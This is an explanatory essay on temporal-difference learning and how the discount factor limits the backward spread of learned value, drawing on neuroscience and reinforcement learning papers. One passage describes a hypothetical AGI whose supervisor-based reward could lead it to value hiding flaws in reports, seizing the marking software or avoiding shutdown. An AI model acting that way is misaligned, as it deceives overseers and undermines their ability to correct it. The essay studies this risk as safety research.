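# How the Discount Factor Limits the Backward Spread of Learned Value

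## Reward, learned value and the discount factor

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a method an animal or a computer program can use to learn from experience how much reward to expect from its present situation. Reward is a signal, built in by evolution or a programmer, that marks how good the present moment is. Value is the learned estimate of future reward. For example, juice is rewarding to a thirsty monkey. A light that comes on shortly before the juice is not rewarding itself, but after enough repetitions it has value because juice tends to follow it. A predictor is any event, situation or thought that comes before a reward and acquires value because of it.

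Value spreads backward. Once the light has value, whatever reliably comes before it can acquire value too, and so can whatever comes before that. The discount factor, γ (gamma), limits this spread. It is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies value once for every step of delay. Engineers mostly care about γ because it affects how well a program performs, and psychologists because it resembles impatience. It also matters for AI safety, because if a future AI learns what to want in roughly this way, γ helps determine how far its wants can stray from the reward its designers wrote down.

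### The TD update

A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the fatal mistake on move 12. The credit assignment problem is working out which earlier step deserves the credit or the blame. The Transmitter's *What Is Intelligence?* explains that a learner that ties its actions directly to the final reward can learn only the last step of the chain. Richard Sutton developed the TD method in the 1980s to solve this problem. The learner updates each estimate using the next one, so it doesn't have to wait for the end.

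Sutton traces the idea to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which compared its evaluations of two successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier one. Sutton argued for the method partly on practical grounds, saying that it needs less storage, spreads the computation over time, and produces better predictions from the same experience.

In its simplest form the update is:

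V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the learner's current situation and s′ is its situation one step later. V(s) is the current estimate of the value of s, and r is the reward received between s and s′. The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error each update corrects.

The term in square brackets is the TD error. Its first part, r + γV(s′), is a second estimate of the value of s, and is slightly better informed because it uses the reward and next state that the learner has now observed. A positive error means that things are going better than estimated, and it raises V(s). A negative error lowers V(s), and learning stops when the error averages zero.

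If learning succeeds, the estimates settle at the expected discounted sum of future rewards, which is the next reward in full, plus γ times the one after it, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives this definition and notes that a step can be any successive stage of decision, not necessarily a fixed length of time. Its examples of actions range from setting the voltage on a robot's motor to going to graduate school. So γ = 0.9 can't be converted into a discount rate per second without knowing how long the steps last.

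### A tone, a light and some juice

Suppose a tone sounds, a light comes on one step later, and juice worth 1 arrives one step after that. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The learning rate α is 0.5, which is faster than most real learning but keeps the arithmetic short. The values of the tone and the light both start at zero. The tone comes at unpredictable moments, so we can treat the wait before it as having no value throughout.

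On the first trial, the tone's value stays at 0 when the light follows it, because there is no reward yet and the light's value is also 0. The juice then delivers a reward of 1. The error is therefore 1, and the light's value rises by half the error, to 0.5.

On the second trial, the light produces an error before any juice appears, because it now has value of its own. This error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and it raises the tone's value to about 0.23. The juice still produces an error, but only half as large as before. By the third trial, the tone also produces a positive error when it sounds.

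| Trial | Error at tone | Error at light | Error at juice | Tone's value afterwards | Light's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| After many trials | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The error first occurs at the juice, then moves to the light and finally to the tone, the only event in the sequence that is still unpredicted. If the juice now does not arrive, the error at that moment is 0 − 1 = −1.

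In the table, the tone could not gain any value until the light had some, so a predictor many steps back gains its first value only after many trials. The tone's value also stops at 0.90, however long training continues, because one step of discounting removes a tenth. On a longer chain, this loss compounds with each step.

### The same shift in dopamine neurons

Recordings from the brains of monkeys show a pattern very like the error columns of that table. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) brought together recordings from single neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger that reaches brain areas involved in motivation and movement. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received fruit juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days,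 the burst came when the light came on, and the juice, now fully predicted, produced no burst.

The most telling trials were those in which the monkey made a mistake and got no juice. Firing dropped well below its normal rate just when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light and with no other signal in between. Neurons that only responded to pleasant things would not show this drop. Firing rose when the outcome was better than predicted, stayed the same when it was as predicted and fell when it was worse, as a TD error does. In further recordings, the burst at the juice returned when the juice arrived half a second early or late.

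The match is not perfect. Dopamine neurons also fired at novel stimuli, usually only for the first few presentations, and they mostly ignored unpleasant events such as a puff of air to the hand. Still, the basic finding has become standard in the field. The review *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) treats the reward prediction errors in dopamine neurons as an implementation of the basic constructs of reinforcement learning theory, the branch of computer science that includes TD learning.

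In the 1997 paper, the chain with two cues was a prediction, so it deserves more caution. Schultz and colleagues simulated a learner that received one cue at time step 10, a second at step 20 and a reward at step 60, and the error moved back to the first cue. They predicted that real neurons would behave the same way, and that leaving out the second cue after training would produce a dip when that cue was due.

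In that simulation, the learned value rises to 1 at every point between the first cue and the reward. The equations give that result when γ equals 1, which means no discounting. The paper's formulas include γ, but its best-known illustration of value moving backward shows no decrease along the way. How steeply real dopamine neurons discount has to be measured separately.

Not everything that precedes a reward acquires value. Schultz and colleagues describe an older finding called blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food always follows the pair, but the rat learns nothing about the sound. TD learning explains this result, because the light already predicts the food and leaves no error to learn from. The order in which a learner meets predictors therefore affects which ones acquire value, so two learners with the same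 reward can come to value different things.

### A learning part and a steering part

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has built an account of the whole brain around this kind of learning, with the aim of understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything human intelligence can. A brain-like AGI, which nobody has built, would learn and be motivated by the same kinds of algorithm as the human brain. In 2026 Byrnes substantially revised his series of essays on how to make such an AGI safe, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* summarises the changes.

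Byrnes divides the brain into a part that "learns from scratch", meaning its outputs begin as noise and become useful only through experience, and a part that is largely hardwired by genes. The learning part makes up more than 90 percent of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. The hardwired part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, steers the learning part by sending it training signals, including reward. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents the same division and connects it to an earlier proposal that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

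This division creates a problem that learned value does much to solve. Genes can wire up a response to sweetness on the tongue or to pain, but not to debt or exam grades, because no one can know in advance which neurons in a particular cortex will represent those ideas. The steering part can reward only what it can detect, so an abstract idea has to acquire value by predicting something more basic before it can attract or repel anyone. Byrnes claims that all human desires, including compassion and the love of justice, come directly or indirectly from the hardwired reward.

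Researchers disagree about whether the human cortex starts from noise. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, to disagree with him because they think the cortex has specialised modules shaped by evolution. Computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly are closer to his view. Whichever side is right, the safety question arises for any system in which a fixed reward trains a flexible estimate of value.

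The reward function is the part of such a system that its designer can choose directly. Byrnes describes it as a slot in the source code where programmers can put whatever they like, and warns that nobody yet knows what to put there to get an AGI that cares whether people live or die. Motivation starts with the reward function, but what the AGI pursues from day to day depends on which ideas have acquired value.

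Suppose the programmers deliver reward whenever a supervisor marks a task as well done. Good work predicts the mark, but so do a supervisor's good mood and a report that hides the flaws. Further back in time, access to the marking software, more computing power, or not being switched off might also predict it. The programmers wanted the AGI to value good work, but TD learning will pass value to any of these that predicts the mark well enough.

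The distant predictors raise the main safety concern. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate aims, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. Byrnes argues that this tendency comes from preferences about the future state of the world, especially the distant future (weeks or months away, or longer), because only then do actions that expand future options have time to become useful. An AGI that gave no weight to anything beyond the next minute would have little reason to take such actions. This suggests using a low γ as a safety constraint. Byrnes's model of value in the brain leaves out discounting for simplicity, so it can't be used to judge how well this constraint would work.

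### Why discount at all

People had reasons to discount long before anyone thought of it as a safety measure.

One reason for discounting is mathematical. If a learner runs forever, its total reward is infinite whether it receives 1 or 2 at every step, so maximising the total gives no basis for preferring the larger reward. With γ below 1 and rewards of limited size, the sum is finite. A steady reward of 1 adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, and a steady reward of 2 adds up to 20. The problem does not arise in tasks that have a natural end, such as games, and *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows γ = 1 for these.

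Delayed rewards are also uncertain, since the fruit may rot or a rival may take it. If a reward has a 10 percent chance of vanishing at each step, the chance that it survives three steps is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. Three steps of discounting at γ = 0.9 give it the same weight. On this reading, γ is an estimate of the chance that a reward survives each step, which can be right or wrong.

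Later rewards are also worth less because waiting uses energy and time. An animal that sits by one burrow for an hour misses whatever it could have caught elsewhere. An exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter shows that delay matters for machines too. A robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times. Without discounting, it shows no sign of improving, because an escape after ten thousand steps earns the same return as an escape after ten. With a discount factor below 1, a faster escape earns a higher return.

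These reasons lead to different values of γ. A γ of 0.999999 satisfies the mathematical one, while the other two depend on the risks and opportunities of a particular environment. None of them concerns keeping learned value close to the reward, and lowering γ for that purpose also makes the learner discount future reward more heavily.

Setting γ to 0 stops value from spreading backward, but it also makes the learner ignore later rewards. The tone would stay worthless forever, since its value could only come from the light's value multiplied by zero. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls such a learner "myopic" because it tries to maximise only the immediate reward, even where taking it rules out better rewards later. A monkey that learned this way would drink the juice but place no value on a switch that turned on the light. Any practical proposal would therefore need a γ between 0 and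 1. Can a low γ confine value to the events close to the reward, and what would the learner lose?

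## How much value reaches an early predictor, and the horizon this implies

When events follow one another in a fixed order, the value that finally reaches each one depends only on γ, the size of the reward and the number of steps between that event and the reward.

### The settled value along a chain

In a simple case, a chain of situations always occurs in the same order and has a single reward R at the end and nothing after it. We number the situations backward, so s₀ is the last one before the reward, s₁ comes one step earlier, and so on. In the example of the tone, the light and the juice, the light is s₀ and the tone is s₁.

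Learning stops when the TD error averages zero. At s₀ that happens when V(s₀) = R, because the reward comes next and no further value follows it. No reward comes directly after s₁, so its value has to equal the discounted value of the next situation, which gives V(s₁) = γV(s₀) = γR. In the same way, V(s₂) = γV(s₁) = γ²R. Every further step back adds another factor of γ, so the general result is:

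V(sₖ) = γᵏR

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the learned value of the light settles at 1.00 and that of the tone at 0.90, as in the worked example after many trials. More practice or a higher learning rate brings an estimate to its final value sooner but does not change that value.

Real sequences are less regular, but the formula needs only small changes. If the reward follows a predictor only half the time, the predictor's value halves. If the delay varies, the value depends on the average of γᵏ, which is not the same as γ raised to the average delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a reward of 1 comes after 2 steps half the time and after 20 steps the other half. The average delay is 11 steps, and a fixed delay of 11 steps would give a value of 0.31. The actual value is 0.47, most of it from the 2-step delays. A predictor that is sometimes followed quickly by reward can therefore have a higher value than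 its average delay suggests.

The table shows how strongly the result depends on γ.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at 10 steps, for a reward of 1 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 1/(1−γ) | 2 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
| Half-life | 1 step | 6.6 steps | 69 steps |
| Delay at which 1% is left | 6.6 steps | 44 steps | 458 steps |

The horizon depends mainly on the gap between γ and 1. Raising γ by only 0.09, from 0.9 to 0.99, cuts that gap to a tenth and makes every delay in the table about ten times longer.

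### What the horizon measures mean

The half-life is the delay k at which γᵏ equals one half, which is ln 2 / ln(1/γ) steps. Replacing 2 with 100 gives the delay at which 1 percent of the reward's value is left. Both measure how quickly the value of a single reward shrinks as the predictor gets earlier.

*Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) gives 1/(1−γ) as the common rule of thumb for the effective horizon. Under this rule, a learner with γ = 0.99 takes about 100 future steps into account. The sum of all the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² and so on, equals 1/(1−γ), which is also the value of a steady reward of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, this value equals the undiscounted total of 100 such rewards.

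*Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) proves that discounted regret over an endless future equals 1/(1−γ) periods of ordinary regret, where regret is the amount by which a strategy falls short of the best available one. 1/(1−γ) is also the average number of steps a process lasts if it has a 1−γ chance of ending at each step. With a 1 percent chance, it lasts 100 steps on average.

A single reward 1/(1−γ) steps away still has 25 percent of its value when γ is 0.5, 35 percent when γ is 0.9 and 37 percent when γ is 0.99, so this horizon is not the distance at which value runs out. Saying that a predictor with γ = 0.99 "takes 100 steps into account" is imprecise, because more than a third of the weight lies beyond step 100.

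Authors define "effective horizon" differently. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses it for the delay beyond which half of the total weight lies. With ordinary discounting, this is the half-life, ln 2 / ln(1/γ). The more common definition is 1/(1−γ), which Hutter calls the "quasi-horizon". A learner with γ = 0.99 thus has an effective horizon of 69 steps by Hutter's definition and 100 by the more common one, so a claim that a system has "a horizon of 100 steps" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

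Value falls by the same proportion with each additional step of delay, so none of these measures marks a cutoff. With γ = 0.99, value falls by 1 percent when the delay grows from 99 steps to 100, and by another 1 percent when it grows from 100 to 101.

De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, bound how much the rewards beyond a given delay can add to a value. If no single reward is larger than Rmax, the rewards beyond h steps can change a value by at most γʰRmax/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the rewards beyond step 100 could still contribute almost 37, out of a possible total of 100. To guarantee that the rewards left out contribute no more than 0.01, a designer would have to include 917 steps, about nine times the nominal horizon.

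Raising γ also adds weight to rewards at every delay, rather than shifting weight from near rewards to distant ones. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, observe that the value for any γ contains the values for all smaller ones. Their method splits a long-horizon value into a short-horizon value and a series of differences, each between one horizon and the next longer one. The effective horizon doubles at each step in the series, and the learner trains all the parts in parallel. On the simple chain, the difference between the values for γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 is 0.09 at one step from the reward, 0.56 at ten steps and 0.71 at 25 steps, close to its peak. The difference shrinks at longer delays because the value for γ = 0.99 also falls toward zero.

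### A horizon that grows and a horizon that ends

With a constant γ, the horizon stays the same for as long as the learner runs. Hutter objects that any fixed horizon will be too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and a designer often can't know in advance which kind of task the agent will face.

Hutter's alternative is power discounting, in which a reward's weight depends on when it arrives, counted from the start of the agent's life. In one version, a reward at step t has weight 1/(t(t+1)). The weights from step t onward then sum to 1/t, and those from step 2t onward sum to half that, 1/(2t). An agent of age t therefore has half of its remaining weight in the next t steps. By Hutter's half-weight measure, its horizon is 10 steps at age 10 and 1,000 steps at age 1,000.

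Other versions use a weight of 1/t^(1+ε), with ε positive, and the horizon again grows in proportion to the agent's age. It is about 0.4 times the age when ε = 2 and about three times the age when ε = 0.5. Hutter finds this appealing partly because people who are k years old perhaps seldom plan more than k years ahead. The agent is also consistent over time, because each weight is tied to a fixed date. The relative importance of two future rewards never changes as they approach, so the agent has no reason to drop a plan merely because time has passed.

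Power discounting is a very poor choice for anyone who wants short-sightedness as a safeguard, because the agent would pass a test of short-sightedness early in its life and fail the same test later, with no change to its code. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which works with general discount schemes of this type, gives a condition that prevents this. The horizon has a fixed upper limit at all ages if the remaining weight shrinks faster than a geometric sequence, which loses the same fraction at every step. Power discounting fails the condition because the fraction lost per step keeps shrinking as the agent ages.

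Fixed-horizon TD learning does have a cutoff. De Asis and colleagues replace the single value estimate with a series of them, one for each horizon from 1 step up to some maximum. The estimate for horizon h learns from the estimate for horizon h−1 in the next situation:

Vʰ(s) ← Vʰ(s) + α[r + γVʰ⁻¹(s′) − Vʰ(s)]

The estimate for horizon 0 is always zero, since no reward can arrive in zero steps. On the chain, a learner with a maximum horizon of 3 gives value to s₀, s₁ and s₂ but none to s₃ or any earlier situation, however large the reward. The learner can also use γ = 1. Then s₀, s₁ and s₂ all have the full value R, and value drops from R to zero between s₂ and s₃.

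De Asis and colleagues wanted stable learning and had no safety purpose in mind. An ordinary TD estimate is updated partly from itself, and in some conditions this feedback makes the estimates grow without limit. In their method, each estimate is updated from one with a shorter horizon, down to the shortest, which is updated from a known value of zero.

Learning values over a fixed horizon of 100 steps takes more computation than ordinary TD, because it needs 100 estimates instead of one. Storing the last ten rewards and updating in jumps of ten steps cuts the work from 100 operations per step to 19. This reduction is harder to achieve when the learner also chooses its actions, because the best action may differ between horizons.

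*Explorations in the Foundations of Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis, 2024) compared a hard cutoff with a discount factor of the same nominal horizon in a slippery maze. The learner lost 1 point per step until it reached the exit, and each move it chose had a 75% chance of being replaced by a random one. The shortest route took 14 steps, but with the slipping even the best possible strategy needed about 62 on average. Some learners had a fixed horizon of 8, 16, 32 or 48 steps. Others had discount factors from 0.875 to 0.979, chosen so that 1/(1−γ) matched those horizons.

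The learner with a fixed horizon of 8 performed poorly because it had to come within 8 steps of the exit by chance before its estimates could guide its moves. The learner with a fixed horizon of 16 performed best. The discounting learners performed much like one another, including the one with a nominal horizon of 8. De Asis takes this as support for the view that discounting includes a good deal of information from beyond the nominal horizon. The support is indirect and comes from one small maze, but the arithmetic is consistent with it. With γ = 0.875, about 34 percent of a reward's value is left at 8 steps, and even a much smaller difference can be enough to rank one move above another.

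### When a faint value still drives behaviour

A learner that always picks the option with the highest value will pick it however small that value is. Suppose a monkey with a γ of 0.5 sits in an empty room with a switch that leads to juice ten steps later. The switch has a value of 0.001. If pressing it takes no effort and nothing else in the room has any value, the monkey presses it, because 0.001 is more than zero. If there is also a raisin worth 0.01 on the other side of the room, the monkey goes for the raisin instead.

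Noise matters in the same way as a rival, because both value estimates and the process of comparing them fluctuate. Suppose the comparison between two options has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A learner choosing between an option worth 0.001 and a worthless one would pick the better option about 50.8 percent of the time, barely better than chance. With γ = 0.9, the same option would be worth 0.35, and the learner would almost never choose wrongly. A noisy learner can therefore miss a distant reward under a steep discount, while a precise learner is much less likely to. For example, a computer that stores values in the usual 64-bit format can halve 1 more than a thousand times before it rounds the result to zero.

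The most direct experiment on this question comes from van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*. They built a chain of 50 situations with a reward at each end and none in between. In every situation the learner could try to go left or right, and left was always the better choice, whatever γ was. A learner scored 1 if it preferred left in all 50 situations and 0 otherwise. To remove the effects of luck in exploration, they updated every action in every situation more than 100,000 times.

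At γ = 0.5, situations in the middle of such a chain have values below a ten-millionth of the rewards at the ends. A learner that kept a separate table entry for each action in each situation still did well at every discount factor, so small values alone did not prevent it from learning.

In other runs, van Seijen and colleagues made the learner generalise by using features that each covered two, three or five neighbouring situations, so that learning about one situation also changed the estimates for its neighbours. The features could in principle still represent all the correct values, but performance in these runs collapsed once γ dropped below a threshold, and the threshold was higher for wider features.

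Van Seijen and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that the difference in value between going left and going right had become too small. They made all the rewards 100 times larger, which also makes the differences 100 times larger, and found no significant change. They also added 100 to all the values, which made the differences smaller relative to the values, and again found no significant change.

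Van Seijen and colleagues propose that learners do poorly at low discount factors because the gap in value between the better and the worse action varies so much in size. The gap is large near a reward and many orders of magnitude smaller far away, and a learner that shares features between situations has to fit both at once. When they had the learner store the logarithm of each value, which makes the gaps more even, it performed much better at low discount factors.

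A low γ alone cannot be relied on to keep distant predictors from affecting behaviour. Whether a faint value has an effect depends on how the learner represents its values, and engineers have good reason to improve that representation. The logarithmic version also has a limit, because one of its settings determines the smallest value it can represent accurately, but the programmer chooses that setting separately from γ.

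### Larger and recurring rewards

Acting usually takes effort. If the effort of pressing the switch is equivalent to a reward of 0.01, a predictor of a reward of 1 can motivate the monkey to press it only if the predictor's value is above 0.01. The last row of the table shows that the value falls to this threshold at delays of 6.6, 44 and 458 steps for the three discount factors.

A larger reward extends the limit by the number of steps of discounting needed to cancel the increase. For a reward 1,000 times larger, that number is the k for which γᵏ equals 1/1,000, or ln 1,000 / ln(1/γ). The limit extends by about 10 steps when γ is 0.5, 66 when γ is 0.9 and 687 when γ is 0.99.

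Reach therefore grows only with the logarithm of the reward, and each doubling of the reward extends it by one half-life. A designer who caps the reward and knows roughly how much value is needed to outweigh the effort of acting can estimate how far back a single reward could motivate action. This estimate is less sensitive to errors in the reward's size when the discount is steep. An error of a factor of 1,000 moves the limit by about ten steps at γ = 0.5, compared with hundreds at γ = 0.99.

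The value of recurring rewards spreads further back than that of a single reward, because the rewards add up. A reward of 1 at every step, with the first arriving k steps later than an immediate reward would, has the value γᵏ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, this stream is worth 100 if it starts immediately, and about as much as one immediate reward of 1 if it starts 458 steps later. The delay that reduces the stream's value to about 1 is 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and one step at γ = 0.5.

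Later rewards add less to the stream's value when the rewards are further apart. With one reward every ten steps, the whole stream is worth 10.5 times its first reward at γ = 0.99, about 1.5 times at γ = 0.9, and 1.001 times at γ = 0.5, where the later rewards add almost nothing.

The rewards in the sum can be of different kinds. Money, for example, leads to food, warmth and company, so its value as a predictor includes the discounted value of all three. The total can be large even when each discounted reward would be too small to matter on its own.

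### From steps to seconds

The following formula links a discount per step to real time:

γ = exp(−Δt/τ)

Here Δt is the length of a step, exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and τ (tau) is the time constant, which is how long a reward's value takes to fall to about 37 percent. The half-life in seconds is about 0.69τ. Because the discount is exponential, two half-second steps discount a reward by exactly as much as one full-second step.

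The second column of the next table keeps γ at 0.99 as the step length changes. The third column gives the γ needed at each step length to keep the time constant at 100 seconds.

| Length of a step | 1/(1−γ) in real time when γ = 0.99 | γ that gives τ = 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 0.9999 |
| 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.999 |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 0.990 |
| 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 0.905 |
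| 1 minute | 100 minutes | 0.549 |

The same γ of 0.99 can thus mean a horizon of one second or of more than an hour and a half. Even a γ close to 1 can discount rewards steeply over short periods. De Asis gives the example of a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds. At that rate, a γ of about 0.98 per step halves the value of a reward with every second of delay.

Two different discount factors can also describe the same degree of patience. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* gives a γ of 0.99 for a portfolio that an investor adjusts every trading day and 0.95 for one adjusted every week. The horizons are 100 trading days and 20 weeks, which are the same length of time because a week has five trading days.

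Engineers who care about physical time therefore set the horizon first and work out γ from it. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* does this for a rotating detonation engine. It uses the simpler rule γ = 1 − Δt/T, where T is the desired horizon in units of time. This rule closely matches the exponential formula when steps are short compared with the horizon. With a step of 10 and a horizon of 100, the rule gives 0.9 and the exponential formula gives 0.905, but with a step half as long as the horizon, they give 0.5 and 0.61.

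The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses that the discount factor is part of the learner's objective, not a fact about its sampling interval. A programmer who makes a robot's control loop ten times faster without changing γ therefore changes the robot's objective and shortens its horizon to a tenth of its former length in real time. Slowing the loop lengthens the horizon, so a safety rule that capped γ without fixing the step length would not limit the horizon in seconds.

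On the chain, s₀ has the full value R even though the reward arrives one step later, so the last step isn't discounted. De Asis points out that this step takes as much real time as any other, and proposes starting the discounting one step sooner. If all steps are equally long, this shrinks every value by the same factor and doesn't affect which action is chosen. The change matters when step lengths vary, because the usual formula gives an action full credit for the next reward even after an unusually long wait.

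De Asis tried both versions on a simulated servo motor, using a learning method that directly adjusts the tendency to act rather than working through value estimates. The intervals varied around 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds, with an occasional pause of about a second. Discounting sooner gave better control at high learning rates, and its performance improved as the intervals became longer.

### Eligibility traces

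Shorter steps also lengthen the chain. A ten-second delay has ten links if each step lasts one second, but 1,000 links if each step lasts ten milliseconds. If value moves back one link per trial, the first predictor in the longer chain would gain nothing for about 1,000 trials.

Eligibility traces solve this problem. The learner keeps a number, called a trace, for every situation. Each visit to a situation raises its trace by 1, and at every step the learner multiplies all the traces by γλ, where λ (lambda) is a setting between 0 and 1. When a TD error occurs, the learner corrects the values of all recent situations at once, each in proportion to its trace. This version of TD learning is called TD(λ).

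In the earlier example of the tone, the light and the juice, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. Now let λ be 0.9. When the juice first arrives, the error is 1. The light's trace is 1, so its value rises to 0.5, as before. The tone's trace has faded for one step, to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the tone's value rises to about 0.41 on the first trial. Without traces it stayed at zero. After two trials the tone's value is 0.63 instead of 0.23, and after five it is 0.86 instead of 0.73.

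With an eligibility trace, the tone's value still settles at 0.90. The trace determines how the learner shares out a TD error among past situations. The formula for the error itself contains γ but not λ. Once the light is worth 1 and the tone 0.90, every TD error in the sequence is zero, so the trace has no further effect on the values.

That holds when the learner has a separate estimate for each situation and each situation includes everything relevant to what comes next. When situations share features, as in the harder version of the 50-step chain, the learner usually can't get all the values right, and λ affects which approximation it ends up with. If the learner estimates value as a weighted sum of features and learns about its own behaviour, its average squared error is guaranteed to end up no more than (1−γλ)/(1−γ) times the smallest possible. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 100 when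 λ is 0, about 11 when λ is 0.9 and exactly 1 when λ is 1. These are upper limits, and in practice an intermediate λ often works best.

A high λ gives distant predictors credit straight away, but it can't make up for a low γ, because the trace fades by a factor of γ at every step even when λ is 1. After one rewarded trial, with all values starting at zero, a predictor k steps back gains at most αγᵏR. At γ = 0.5 and ten steps, that is less than a thousandth of the reward.

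## How value can reach past the horizon

Value can reach further back than it does on the simple chain only if the learner applies γ fewer times or uses a different γ.

### A thought held in mind

Byrnes gives the example of someone downstairs who feels cold, thinks of a cosy sweater, spends thirty seconds walking upstairs and puts it on. The view changes along the way, but the idea of the sweater stays in mind until the sweater is on. Byrnes argues that the brain therefore doesn't have to pass value back through the walk a fraction of a second at a time. Because the idea is still active when the reward arrives, one step of learning can link the two.

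Suppose γ is 0.56 per second, which halves value about every 1.2 seconds. If the learner treats the walk as a chain of 30 one-second steps, the share of the reward's value that reaches the bottom of the stairs is 0.56³⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If it treats the whole walk as one step, the share is 0.56.

Byrnes sets time-discounting aside in this model, so we can't tell from the example whether thirty seconds with one idea would count as one step. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) built a TD model in which a single situation can last for many time steps, and the learner discounts by the time it spends in that situation. Under that rule, the idea of the sweater is again worth only 3 × 10⁻⁸ when it first occurs.

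There is also a case in between. Suppose the learner updates every second but stores a single value V for the idea, and bases its estimate on nothing else. During each second of waiting, the TD error is γV − V, which pulls V down. When the reward R arrives, the error is R − V, which pulls it up. Learning settles when the one upward correction balances the thirty downward ones:

R − V = 30(1 − γ)V, so V = R / (1 + 30(1 − γ))

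With γ = 0.56, this gives about 0.07 of the reward, which is much less than 0.56 but over two million times the value left after the chain. The loss also grows slowly with time, so an idea held for five minutes would settle at about 0.0075 of the reward. A learner that also tracked its position on the stairs could fit the steeper exponential curve and would lose this advantage.

Nobody knows which of these cases is closest to how the brain works. Kurth-Nelson and Redish call it an open question whether real subjects discount a delay differently depending on whether they represent it as one long state or ten short ones.

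In Byrnes's own version, there is no loss during the wait. The hardwired part of the brain treats the current estimate as correct until it detects something that confirms or contradicts it, so waiting produces no error. In Byrnes's example, the brain starts the production of digestive enzymes when it expects food. But if no food comes for a long time, the hardwired part stops production regardless of the estimate, and the estimate falls. The maximum wait therefore sets a horizon that doesn't depend on γ.

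Byrnes also defines value differently in this model. He thinks the brain estimates something closer to the next reward, whenever it comes, than to the sum of all future rewards. If the sweater is worth 1 and a cup of tea ten minutes later is also worth 1, the undiscounted sum is 2 but the next reward is 1. The two definitions give the same value in a game of Go, where the only reward comes at the end. Byrnes prefers the next-reward definition partly because a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20, but he acknowledges that the truth may be somewhere in between.

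Without discounting, a learner that estimates the next reward can pass value back over any length of time with no reward, but rewards after the first one don't affect its estimate. The tea adds value to the idea of the sweater only if the reward for putting on the sweater already reflects the prospect of tea. Byrnes's model allows this, because reward in the model is the hardwired part's assessment of how good things are now, including any prospects it can detect.

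### Actions grouped into long units

Walking upstairs takes dozens of movements but perhaps only one decision. Reinforcement learning researchers call a behavior chosen as a single unit an option. An option consists of a rule for acting, a rule for when to stop, and the set of situations in which it can start. A learner that chooses between options makes far fewer decisions before reaching a reward, so it seems to avoid discounting.

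With the standard formula it isn't one. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) give this update for Q(s, o), the value of starting option o in situation s:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

Here k is the number of time steps the option took, r is the discounted reward collected during those steps, and "max" selects the best option available in the new situation s′. The update discounts later value by γᵏ rather than γ, so an option that lasts 100 steps shrinks it as much as 100 single steps would. At γ = 0.9, about 0.00003 of that value remains.

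Options make value spread faster. Sutton and colleagues tested them in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with γ = 0.9 and a goal in one hallway. The program had an accurate model of the grid and repeatedly updated the value of every cell. After two rounds, accurate values had spread only two cells from the goal with single moves, but had reached every cell in all four rooms with options for walking to a hallway. These values still discount every step of the walk, so options, like eligibility traces, speed up learning without changing the final values.

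In *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of the field, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) still apply γ at every time step in their formula for the reward of an option. They write that an agent with options plans over "a much shorter effective horizon", but they mean that the problem becomes easier to solve, because hundreds of steps may shrink to a handful of decisions.

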